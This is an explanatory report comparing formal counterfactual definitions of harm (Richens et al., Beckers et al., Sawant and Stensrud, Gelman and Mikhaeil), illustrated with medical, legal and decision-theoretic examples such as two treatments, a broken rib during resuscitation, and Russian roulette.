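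Later researchers have chosen baselines to suit their problems. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, use the existing standard of care when there are several treatments. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, one of which does better on average, without a fixed default. It also separates the harm rate (the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average) from the size of their losses. In the two-treatment example, these are the same number because the only possible loss is 1. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a baseline decision to define how much harm an AI system itself expects to cause, and argues that outsiders can roughly estimate this from the system's behaviour.

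### Harm aversion is not risk aversion

It may seem that an agent could avoid harm just by being cautious. Richens and colleagues argue against this with a story about investment. Alice invests $80 in the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She then asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three options:

- It can multiply her investment by any number from 0 to 20.
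- It can make a clever trade that adds $10 to her return, whatever the market does.
- It can cancel the investment and give her back $80.

The default action is to leave the investment as it is.

An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. Alice's expected return is then $2,000, but if she would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how spread out the possible returns are. If the penalty is very small, it also multiplies the investment by 20. As the penalty grows, the assistant reduces the multiple to 1.6 and then cancels the investment. It never makes the clever trade, even though that would make Alice $10 richer for certain. The trade leaves her exposed to market fluctuations, and the assistant penalizes these in full, although Alice had accepted them before it got involved.

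A harm-averse assistant penalizes an action only for leaving Alice with less than she would have had under the default. The clever trade causes no harm in this sense. Cancelling the investment causes an expected harm of about $51, because Alice would often have earned more than $80. The harm-averse assistant therefore never cancels.

However, the assistant can still take large risks. Each time it adds another multiple of the original investment, the expected benefit rises by about $108 and the expected harm by about $8, a ratio of 13 to 1. It therefore multiplies the investment by 20 unless lambda is above about 11.9, in which case it switches to the clever trade. With a lambda of 10, the assistant would count each dollar of harm eleven times and still make a bet that has a 16% chance of losing money, with an average loss of over $1,000 when it does. Most people would not want this from an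 assistant they had asked to avoid harm. The story shows that risk aversion and harm aversion are different, but Alice probably wants some of each.

### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the act and its outcome. Expected return and risk aversion are factual. They prove that no way of building harm aversion into a factual objective is safe in every environment. This includes giving a death after Treatment 2 a lower score than a death after Treatment 1.

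An act is called strictly harmful if another act has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when Treatment 1 is available. Maximizing harm-penalized utility never leads to a strictly harmful choice if lambda is positive. But for any factual objective, some change in how acts lead to outcomes will make the objective permit a strictly harmful choice, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. This theorem assumes that there are at least two options besides the default, and that the best result of any option is better than the worst result of any other.

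The proof works much like changing the allergy in the treatment example. Suppose two treatments have the same expected utility and expected harm, and we change which patients the first treatment kills without changing how many die. In one arrangement, more of them are people who would have lived without treatment, so the first treatment is more harmful than the second. In another, fewer are, so it is less harmful. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both arrangements, because the outcome statistics are identical. If it favours one treatment, it is wrong in one of the arrangements, and if it is indifferent, it permits the wrong choice in both.

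The theorem is correct, but it is a weaker objection to ordinary machine learning than it sounds. It shows that a bad environment exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter it. An agent with the right objective would have the same difficulty if it had only outcome statistics, because it could not tell which arrangement it was in. To do better, it needs to know the causal mechanism, and Richens and colleagues mostly assume that this knowledge is available.

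When it is not, they suggest using an upper limit on the harm. If patients either live or die, the harm cannot exceed the share who would live without treatment or the share who die with it, whichever is smaller. In the example, these shares are 0.5 and 0.2 for both treatments, so the limit is 0.2 for both, and an agent that relied on it could no longer tell the treatments apart.

### The broken rib

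Richens and colleagues do not discuss resuscitation, but their formula is easy to apply to the patient with the broken rib. If the default is no compressions, the harm is max(0, 0 − 0.9) = 0 and the benefit is 0.9.

Harm aversion makes no difference here, because lambda multiplies a harm of zero. The harm-penalized utility of the compressions is 0.9 whether lambda is 1 or 1,000. The basic formula measures overall harm, which works well if the only question is whether to save the patient, but less well if we also care how. Suppose a careless rescuer breaks six ribs instead of one, leaving the patient with a utility of 0.7. The harm is still zero. The careful rescue scores 0.2 higher in ordinary utility, but the injuries don't get the extra weight we wanted to give them.

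One solution is to change the default to competent compressions, which makes the harm of the careless rescue 0.2. Another is the path-specific version of the measure, which Richens and colleagues developed for more complicated cases. The compressions affect the patient's utility along two causal paths, by restarting the heart and by breaking a rib. To measure harm along one path, the modeller works out what the default action would have changed on that path and keeps everything else as it actually was.

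In the imagined outcome for the fracture path, the patient survives, as they actually did, but the rib stays intact, as it would have without compressions. This outcome has a utility of 1, so the path-specific harm is max(0, 1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

This is the component harm that the basic formula missed. It lowers the harm-penalized utility of the compressions to 0.9 − 0.1λ. A rescuer with a moderate λ still compresses the chest but has an extra reason to do it carefully. If λ is above 9, the rescuer would let the patient die.

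Richens and colleagues mention that lambda could differ between paths. They suggest a high value for harm that an agent causes directly and a lower one for harm that occurs through other people's actions. A designer could similarly give the fracture path a small lambda, so that fractures influenced the choice of technique but never prevented a rescue.

One drawback of the path-specific measure is that it compares the patient with someone who survived without compressions, which was impossible for this patient. Another is that the first theorem's result, that benefit minus harm equals the patient's gain in utility, no longer holds. If we hold the fracture fixed and vary only survival, the imagined patient is dead with a broken rib. Assuming that this also has a utility of 0, the benefit along the survival path is 0.9. Subtracting the harm of 0.1 gives 0.8, but the patient gained 0.9.

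*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by changing the paths one after another. Applied to the rib example, the sequence starts with death (0), moves to survival without a fracture (1), and ends with survival with a fracture (0.9). The steps are a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.1, which add up to the overall gain of 0.9.

Yan and colleagues count how many people each path makes worse off, rather than how much they lose. In one of their examples, a treatment leaves everyone as well off as before. Its direct effect is bad for half of the population and good for the other half, and a side effect cancels the direct effect in both. Nobody is harmed overall, but the direct effect harms the first half and the side effect harms the second. Yan and colleagues describe notions of harm as inherently normative and do not claim that theirs is universally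 correct.

### The thief and the shooter

Path-specific harm also helps with backup causes. When Bob breaks Feit's kneecap and Peter would otherwise have done it, we can hold fixed the fact that Peter did nothing. The kneecap would then have stayed intact without Bob's blow, so Bob's act was harmful. But this raises the question of when we may hold a fact fixed. Richens and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two cases.

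In one example, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is about to steal all of it. Alice robs Bob first and takes $1. Eve cannot rob Bob once someone else has, so he keeps the other dollar.

In the other case, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can see Bob and has a gun. She shoots him, and he dies painlessly.

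The two cases have the same causal model. Alice's act causes a moderately bad outcome for Bob and prevents Eve from causing a worse one. On Richens and colleagues' scale, Bob's utility is 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The default is for Alice to do nothing, in which case Eve acts and Bob ends up with 0. The total harm of Alice's act is therefore max(0, 0 − 1), which is 0. If we instead hold fixed that Eve did nothing, Bob would have had 2 under the default, and the path-specific harm is 2 − 1, which is 1.

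The figures are the same in both cases, but the intuitive judgements differ. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, which fits the path-specific figure. Richens and colleagues accept other philosophers' view that, intuitively, the shooter did not harm Bob, which fits the total. Always using the total would therefore miss the harm in the robbery, while the path-specific figure would count the shooter as harming Bob.

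They therefore use a different measure for each case. Alice fired precisely because of the effect on Eve, so they think it would be perverse to leave that effect out. For the robbery, they want to know what Alice did to Bob regardless of how it affected Eve.

Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the results, and they ask for a more principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues answer that harm is always relative to a query, which specifies a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, if desired, a set of paths. Medical researchers also have to specify what to compare a treatment with and which of its effects to include, and treatment effects are not usually considered arbitrary for that reason. On this view, "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because the shot was directly harmful but not harmful overall.

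This is a convincing defence of the definition, but a less convincing account of why we judge the two cases differently. If we choose the path after deciding who did harm, we cannot use the number to justify that decision. The designers of an autonomous system would also need to choose its paths in advance, using a rule that works for cases they have not thought of. One possible rule is to include the effects that the agent was aiming at. This would explain the verdict on the shooter, but it makes the amount of harm depend on the agent's intentions, so someone who fired the same shot at Bob out of malice, unaware of Eve, would have done more harm.

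Another possible explanation for the difference is that people are judging whether Alice acted wrongly rather than how much harm she did. We could then report a total harm of 0 and a direct harm of 1 in both cases, and say that the shooter, unlike the thief, had a justification for the direct harm.

The shared causal model also leaves out that the thief could probably have warned Bob about Eve, in which case Bob would have kept both dollars. The shooter had no comparable option. If the default for the thief is to warn Bob, the total harm of the robbery is 1, while the total harm of the shooting is still 0. These values match the intuitive verdicts without any choice of path. If we stipulate that a warning was impossible, it is less obvious that the thief left Bob any worse off, and easier to believe that we object to the stealing rather than to any harm.

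## Harm measured against a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a different kind of baseline. Instead of a default action, they choose a default utility, which is a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. It might be the well-being of someone in good health, or whatever a person in that situation could reasonably expect. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

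- The person ends up with a utility below the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The first condition separates harm from failure to benefit. If a man thinks about giving his golf clubs to a friend and then keeps them, the friend misses out on a benefit. But the friend had no reason to expect the clubs, so a sensible default is the friend's life without them, and he does not fall below it.

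The second condition matters when no available action can bring a person up to the default. Suppose an operation can give only temporary relief from an incurable disease. After a successful operation, the patient's utility is still far below a healthy person's, but the surgeon has not harmed them, because no alternative would have left them better off.

In the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues turn this definition into an amount:

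harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here d is the default utility (earlier it was the default action), u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under the alternative. The "min" caps the comparison at the default, so missing out on anything above the default does not count as harm. If the default is 0.8, and someone ends up with 0.5 when they could have had 1, the harm is 0.3. The harm is the largest result if several alternatives pass the causal test, and zero if none does.

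### When one threat forestalls another

Under the usual legal test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example where this test fails. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

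Halpern lets the modeller change the act while holding some facts fixed at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because if we remove it, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whatever else we hold fixed.

Earlier versions of the definition also let the modeller give facts values they did not have, such as by supposing that Billy never threw. Halpern removed that option, which made the definition simpler. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, so the case for his definition depends on how well it handles examples.

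The same problem arises for harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when a nearby rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account the bombing did not harm them. But the rebels did not kill them. If we hold that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing did harm them. Bob's blow to Feit's kneecap is harmful for the same reason, so we need not say that Bob and Peter harmed Feit together.

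Richens and colleagues can reach these verdicts with their path-specific measure, but the modeller has to choose the path. Beckers and colleagues instead count an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it when some set of facts is held fixed. This removes one source of discretion, but the time needed to search all those sets probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues doubt it, and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

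### The car and the fence

In the main example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle in front of it on a highway. It will crash in 8 seconds, but it is designed on the assumption that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, who would have been hurt much worse by hitting the vehicle. On Beckers and colleagues' scale, the driver's utility is 1 if unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the vehicle.

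Suppose the default is that the driver is unhurt. To test whether steering into the fence caused harm, we change that act and hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle. The driver is then unhurt, so the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5.

Few people would stop at that verdict, since the driver would really have ended up with 0 otherwise. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which adds a third condition that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, must not lead to a worse outcome than the actual one. Steering into the fence fails this condition, so it was a harm but not a strict harm. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed the driver and argue that the harm was justified.

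The driver may object that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt. We can represent this claim by adding a third option to the model, in which the car alerts him. If he is right, this option leads to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed, and the car did strictly harm him. We cannot determine from the definition whether he is right, but we can use it to see that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

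Beckers and colleagues think that harm and strict harm rarely differ, and they leave strict harm out of most of their quantitative work. The distinction is essential for beneficial harms, however, because an act that injures someone while saving them from something worse can be a harm without being a strict harm.

The thief who takes $1 from Bob before a worse thief can take $2 is another example. If the default is for Bob to keep his $2, her theft is a harm of 1 but not a strict harm. The same is true of the shooter who spares Bob from torture, because the two cases have the same causal model. A modeller who wants different verdicts can lower Bob's default in the shooting case, on the grounds that as a captive he could not expect to survive. The difference in verdicts then comes from the choice of a default utility, whereas for Richens and colleagues it came from the choice of a path.

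### The broken rib

A rib broken during resuscitation can be modelled in the same way as the crash into the fence, though Beckers and colleagues do not discuss resuscitation. For the patient with brittle ribs whose heart only immediate compressions could have restarted, we set the default at 1, the utility of being alive and unhurt. We then change the compressions to "no" while holding fixed that the patient's circulation returned. In this imagined case the patient is alive with intact ribs, so the harm is min(1, 1) − 0.9 = 0.1. It is not a strict harm, because without compressions the patient would really have died.

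The harm is also 0.1 for the other patient, whom an ambulance crew would have revived unhurt a few minutes later, but in this case it is strict. The amount alone does not distinguish a fracture that came with a rescue from one that brought no benefit, so a designer who used this measure would also need to record whether the harm was strict.

The measure also assigns more harm to a careless rescue than to a careful one. If the rescuer breaks six ribs and leaves the patient with a utility of 0.7, the harm is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gave both rescues a harm of zero when the default was no compressions.

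These results depend on being allowed to hold circulation fixed. Beckers and colleagues allow changes only to the outcome as a whole, and restored circulation could be seen as either a step on the way to the outcome, like avoiding the stationary vehicle, or part of the outcome itself. If it is part of the outcome, we cannot hold it fixed, and the only alternative to a broken rib is death, so the compressions do no harm.

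They analyse the drowning swimmer in this second way. If the rescuer can only leave her in the river or pull her out and break her arm, the rescue does not harm her. If the rescuer could have pulled her out without breaking her arm, the rescue harms her when the default is being safe and uninjured, but not when the default is drowning. They find the drowning default quite defensible because getting out alive is presumably all that matters to her.

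The table applies the same choices to the patient with the broken rib.

| What the model includes | Default 1 | Default 0.95 | Default 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation as a separate fact | 0.1, not strict | 0.05, not strict | 0 |
| Circulation as part of the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation as part of the outcome, and a technique that spares the rib | 0.1, strict | 0.05, strict | 0 |

The patient's injury is the same throughout. A default of 0.9 is reasonable for someone whose heart has stopped, but the rescuer then gets no credit for sparing the rib. With a default of 1, the rescuer does get credit if the model either treats circulation as a separate fact or includes the gentler technique. Beckers and colleagues do not expect a single correct model, and they give no general method for choosing the default.

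### The two treatments again

With no treatment as the default action, Treatment 1 harmed nobody and Treatment 2 harmed 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 is less harmful, but calculate that it harms 16% of patients and that Treatment 2 harms 20%.

Beckers and colleagues make two changes. They compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, using Halpern's notion of cause. They also set the default utility at that of a cured patient, so every death that a treatment causes is a harm of 1. The table shows where the figures come from. Its last column applies the same method to giving patients no treatment, a case that Beckers and colleagues do not calculate.

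| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Die, but would have lived under another option | 16 | 16 | 46 |
| Die, and would have died under every option | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmed | 16 | 20 | 46 |

Twenty patients die after Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have saved the 16 of them who are not allergic to it. Twenty patients also die after Treatment 2. Ten of them would have recovered without treatment, and Treatment 1 would have saved another six.

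The difference between the treatments therefore comes entirely from the same four patients, who are not robust, are resistant to Treatment 1 and are allergic to Treatment 2. They die whatever the doctor does. If they receive Treatment 2, the drug kills them before the disease can, just as Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. If we hold fixed that the disease did not kill them, they would have lived without the drug, so the drug caused their deaths. If they receive Treatment 1, they die of the disease, and Beckers and colleagues say that no fact can be held fixed that would make Treatment 1 the cause.

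That last step depends on how the allergy works. Suppose Treatment 2 would clear the disease in everyone, but some patients die from a separate allergic reaction. For a patient who dies after Treatment 1, we can then switch to Treatment 2 while holding fixed that no allergic reaction occurred. The patient survives, so Treatment 1 caused this death too. The treatments now harm 20% each, so the measure no longer ranks one above the other. This picture of an allergy seems at least as natural as the one that produces 16%.

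The figure for Treatment 1 also depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of the traits that determine whether Treatment 1 works. On Beckers and colleagues' analysis, Treatment 1 would harm nobody if everyone who dies after it were allergic to Treatment 2, and would harm 20% if none of them were. The figure for Treatment 2 is 20% in either case, because Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it.

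The choice of default matters less here. The same patients count as harmed under any default above 0, but a lower default makes each death a smaller harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. On their own measure, treating nobody is the most harmful of the three options, as the last column of the table shows.

### Is a less effective drug harmful?

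Richens and colleagues reply that this measure always compares an act with the alternative that makes it look worst, and so counts harmless acts as harmful. Treatment 1 doesn't lower anyone's chance of survival compared with no treatment. It counts as harming 16% of patients only because a different drug would have saved them. When a drug works less well than another for some patients, people usually call it less effective for them rather than harmful. Drug trials likewise measure harms against a placebo or control group, not against the best treatment for each individual.

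This objection is strong if the question is whether a drug is dangerous, because on the default-utility measure a safe painkiller could become more harmful whenever somebody invented a better one. The measure makes more sense for judging whether a particular choice left a patient worse off than necessary. Richens and colleagues accept that it may suit a doctor who can foresee how each patient would respond, since we might expect that doctor always to choose the best treatment.

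They also object to counting every cause of a bad outcome as harmful. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch the river. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision caused the death. Counting every such cause as harmful implies that the decision harmed the soldier, even though no decision by the officer could have saved him.

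The third condition does not help, because the soldier's real alternative was equally bad rather than worse. The officer therefore did strict harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case and treat it as an unsolved problem about causation in general. That may be right, but errors in a theory of causation also affect any measure of harm that relies on it.

Beckers and colleagues are more willing to defend their verdict in a case about golf clubs. Alice keeps her clubs rather than giving them to Bob, not knowing that Eve is about to rob him and would be too afraid to do so if he were holding one. Eve harmed Bob only if the default is that nobody robs him, but under that default Alice harmed him too. Richens and colleagues consider this absurd because Alice merely failed to help. Beckers and colleagues accept that she harmed him but deny that this makes her blameworthy, pointing out that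 forest fires also harm people without anyone drawing a moral conclusion.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the measure less useful for choosing what to do. If harm has no moral weight by itself, a decision rule that gives it extra weight needs some further justification when applied to Alice's choice.

### Choosing the default

Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their definition. In the United States, a waiter normally receives a tip and depends on it, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm. Beckers and colleagues similarly suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may have different defaults in mind.

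A default that varies with the situation also lets a billionaire who breaks a leg count as harmed, because the default can be life with an unbroken leg. If harm were measured against a fixed minimum level of welfare, the billionaire would count as unharmed because they would still be above it.

A drawback of this flexibility is that the default can determine what a doctor should do. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication or have surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable but does not cure them, and has a utility of 0.5. Surgery kills the patient with a small probability p and otherwise cures them completely, which has a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 − p, so surgery is the better choice if p is below 0.5.

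Suppose first that the patient regards anything short of normal health as unacceptable, so the default is 1. Beckers and colleagues put the harm of medication at 0.5 and the expected harm of surgery at p. Strictly applied, their formula gives 0.5 × (1 − p) for medication and 0.5 × p for surgery, because it compares each treatment's outcome with the one the same patient would have had under the other treatment. Either way, surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5.

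Now suppose that the patient has taken the medication for years and is used to life on it, so the default is 0.5. The medication then does no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.5 × p. Minimizing harm now favours the medication. Beckers and colleagues think this captures the sensible idea that we should not risk a terrible outcome when we can be sure of one that is good enough.

The idea is sensible when the risk is substantial, but the calculation favours the medication however small the risk p is. A doctor who only minimized harm would refuse to perform an operation that would almost certainly cure the patient but carried a one-in-a-million risk of death. The default explains why the patient may be content to stay on the medication, but the doctor still has to compare the harm with the benefit of a cure.

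Richens and colleagues also raise a case in which a thief steals from Bob and a sympathetic colleague then gives Bob the same amount. If the default is the money he started with, Bob ends up at the default, so on this measure the theft did not harm him. Richens and colleagues think it plainly did, and note that the modeller would have to raise the default by the amount stolen to get that result. Beckers and colleagues answer that this confuses harm with wrongdoing. They have a point, since Bob ends up no poorer, but a court that wanted to know how much the thief took would need a different measure.

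### A range instead of a single level

So far, the default has been one number, with harm below it. Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing it with an interval. An outcome below the lower end can be a harm, one above the upper end can be a benefit, and anything in between is neither.

Tipping illustrates the idea. Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. With a single default of 0.2, which matches the customary 20% tip, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, although the waiter would always prefer more. If Alice has only $5 and gives all of it, she also does no harm, because she has no better alternative. If she gives only $1 of it, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

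More realistically, waiters find a range of tips acceptable, say $15 to $25. If Alice has $30, a tip of $10 is a harm of 0.05 and a tip of $30 is a benefit of 0.05. A tip of $20 is neither, even though the waiter is better off with it than with $15. So, unlike in Richens and colleagues' first theorem, benefit minus harm does not equal the change in utility. Beckers and colleagues accept this asymmetry and suggest that it may be a reason to reconsider standard cost-benefit analysis, which uses the same threshold for harm and benefit.

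The interval lets the measure count either the harm or the benefit of a beneficial harm, but not both. The resuscitated patient has a utility of 0.9. The fracture counts as a harm only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.9, and the rescue counts as a benefit only if the upper end is below 0.9. These conditions cannot both hold, because the lower end cannot be above the upper end. With a default of 1 at both ends, compressions that save the patient's life do a harm of 0.1 and bring no benefit.

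A rescuer using this measure would still compress the chest, because standing by would cause a harm of at least 0.9. But weighing the broken rib against the life saved would require separate utilities for survival and injury, each with its own default.

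## Adding up harm over uncertain outcomes

A doctor has to choose a treatment before knowing how the patient will respond, so a measure of harm has to combine the losses from every possible outcome. One option is the probability of harm, which is the chance that the patient ends up worse off than under the alternative. Another is the expected harm, which also takes account of how much the patient loses. Suppose one drug kills 1 patient in 1,000 who would otherwise have lived, and another gives 300 in 1,000 a mild headache. The headache drug has the higher probability of harm, but the deadly drug has the higher expected harm on any plausible scale of utility. The probability of harm can also fail to rank treatments at all.

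### Three tuberculosis treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud demonstrate this failure with an invented example. A patient has latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The doctor can leave it untreated, prescribe strong antibiotics that cause nausea, or prescribe weaker ones without side effects. There are six possible outcomes, and each one's utility is its place in this list:

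1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics
3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis, as before
5. A cure with some side effects
6. A cure without side effects

Half of the patients on strong antibiotics develop highly resistant tuberculosis, because the side effects and the long course lead them to miss doses. The weak antibiotics cure few people but kill nobody within the year.

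| Option | Results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get highly resistant disease, 1/2 recover with side effects | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get resistant disease, 1/6 recover without side effects | 3.5 |

Sawant and Stensrud apply the rule of switching to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to benefit the patient as to harm them. Trials can only put limits on these probabilities. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics benefits between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harms the rest. So does switching from strong to weak antibiotics. Switching from weak antibiotics back to no treatment benefits between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients. The rule therefore approves all three switches, which together return the patient to no treatment.

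The circle does not depend on an odd pattern of responses. In an appendix, Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier people tend to do better under every treatment. The table shows it as six typical patients. (The printed appendix has weak antibiotics curing the patients in the third row, which contradicts the trial results, so the table corrects it.)

| Number of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
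|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each switch in the circle now benefits four patients and harms two. A hospital that followed the rule would be willing to pay a small fee for each switch, so it could go round the circle indefinitely, losing money without improving anyone's treatment. Economists call this a money pump.

### Why size matters

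In each of these switches, four patients gain one unit each and two lose two units each. The expected benefit and the expected harm are both 4/6, so the switch is neither good nor bad on average. It looks good only if we count the people who gain or lose and ignore how much. Sawant and Stensrud point out that this count gives escaping death the same weight as escaping some side effects.

Giving harm extra weight does not help if we still only count people. For these six patients, the rule approves every switch in the circle unless each harmed patient counts more than twice as much as each patient who benefits, in which case it approves none.

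Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility instead, which can never produce a circle because each treatment gets a single score. But the ranking depends on the utilities. If death scores 0, the three forms of tuberculosis score between 3 and 5, and the cures score 9 and 10, then strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If resistant disease is much worse than latent disease, with scores of 1, 5 and 8 for the three forms, the order reverses. Different utilities can put the treatments in any order, even when the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

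The example is a good reason not to use the probability of harm to choose between several treatments. It is a weaker objection to counterfactual harm in general, because we can still compare each patient's outcomes under two treatments and give harm extra weight, as long as we measure how much each patient loses.

Suppose we switch only if the expected benefit is greater than (1 + λ) times the expected harm, where the harm aversion λ is zero or more. Acceptable switches are then transitive, meaning that if switching from A to B and switching from B to C are both acceptable, so is switching directly from A to C. The following proof is original to this report.

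Let a, b and c be one patient's utility under treatments A, B and C, and let the loss from A to B be max(0, a − b). Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility, so switching from A to B is acceptable when:

average of b − average of a > λ × average loss from A to B

The same holds for switching from B to C. Adding the two inequalities gives:

average of c − average of a > λ × (average loss from A to B + average loss from B to C)

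No patient's loss from A to C can exceed their loss from A to B plus their loss from B to C. Someone who ends up three units lower must have lost at least three units along the way. The right-hand side is therefore at least λ times the average loss from A to C, so the direct switch from A to C is acceptable too. That switch also raises expected utility, so the switch back from C to A cannot be acceptable, and the three switches cannot form a circle.

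The reverse does not hold, because a direct switch can be acceptable when the steps are not. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two genetic types. Drug B is three units better than drug A for the first type and two units worse for the second. Drug C is two units worse than B for the first type and three units better for the second. With a λ of 1, neither step is acceptable, since the benefit is only one and a half times the harm. But C is one unit better than A for both types, so switching directly from A to C harms nobody. A hospital that considers one change at a time could therefore reject both steps, even though it should switch from A to C.

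The rule also favours whatever is already in place. In the tuberculosis example, no switch is acceptable, so the hospital keeps its current option, whether that is no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. Using one default action for every comparison, as Richens and colleagues do, leads to the same result. For the six patients in the table, whichever option is the default has a harm-penalized utility of 3.5, and the other two each have 3.5 − 2λ/3.

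It makes sense to favour the current treatment somewhat for a patient who is doing well on it, because we know that it works for them. This is harder to defend for a new patient, because the current treatment is just the one that the hospital adopted first.

### Keeping the deadlier gun

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue in *Russian roulette* that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd advice even when there are only two options. A player has to play Russian roulette with a revolver with six chambers and one bullet. Someone then offers them one with seven chambers and one bullet. Switching lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7 and changes nothing else.

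If a player's fate with one gun is independent of their fate with the other, 42 typical players divide as follows.

| Out of 42 players | Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Live | Live |
| 6 | Die | Live |
| 5 | Live | Die |
| 1 | Die | Die |

Switching guns saves six players and kills five who would have lived. It is acceptable only if 6 is greater than 5 × (1 + λ), so anyone with a λ above the low threshold of 0.2 keeps the deadlier gun. With a λ of 1, the switch would have to save more than ten players for every five it killed.

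The advice also reverses if the player starts with the other gun. Moving from seven chambers to six would save five players and kill six, which is unacceptable at any λ. Two players with the same values and options would therefore use different guns because they started with different ones.

Part of the oddity comes from assuming that a player's outcomes with the two guns are independent, which the death rates cannot confirm. A single random number between 0 and 1 could instead determine whether each player dies with each gun. A player whose number is below 1/7 would die with either gun, and a player whose number is between 1/7 and 1/6 would die only with the six-chamber gun. The risks would still be 1/6 and 1/7, but switching to the seven-chamber gun would harm nobody and would be recommended for every λ. A player has no obvious reason to care whether the outcomes are independent or linked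 in this way.

Some causal models include every real cause of an outcome and still leave the outcome partly to chance. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that in such models, what would happen under one act must be independent of what would happen under another. That seems right for two cylinders that spin separately. It also means that the five deaths in the table do not result from carelessly assuming independence.

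It is less clear that there are five such players. If nobody spins the six-chamber gun, there may be no fact about where its bullet would have stopped. In the abstract published by LSE, Wingårdh argues that the same problem arises in most standard cases of harm, where it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. On that view, it is not clear that a player who dies with the seven-chamber gun would have survived with the other one.

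### Giving each person a chance instead of a fate

Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by treating potential outcomes as random. They give each player a chance of survival with each gun, 5/6 with six chambers and 6/7 with seven, instead of assuming that the player would definitely live or definitely die. They then compare those chances. Switching to the seven-chamber gun raises every player's chance by 1/42, so the harm is zero and the safer gun is preferred whatever λ is.

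This gives the right answer for roulette, but to apply it elsewhere we must decide which uncertainty to average out. Treatment 2, for example, is deadly to patients with an allergy that the doctor cannot detect. If we assign every patient an 80% chance of survival, the treatment harms nobody, because their chance without treatment is 50%. If we treat the allergy as a fixed fact about each patient, it harms 10% of them, as before.

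In *Stochastic Potential Outcomes*, a discussion published by Gelman (2026), Mikhaeil regards this freedom as an advantage because it lets the modeller say which uncertainty is irrelevant to the decision. In the same discussion, Ang Yu suggests describing the pistol as a random intervention that delivers either a bullet or nothing. Yu thinks this changes the labels but not the mathematics.

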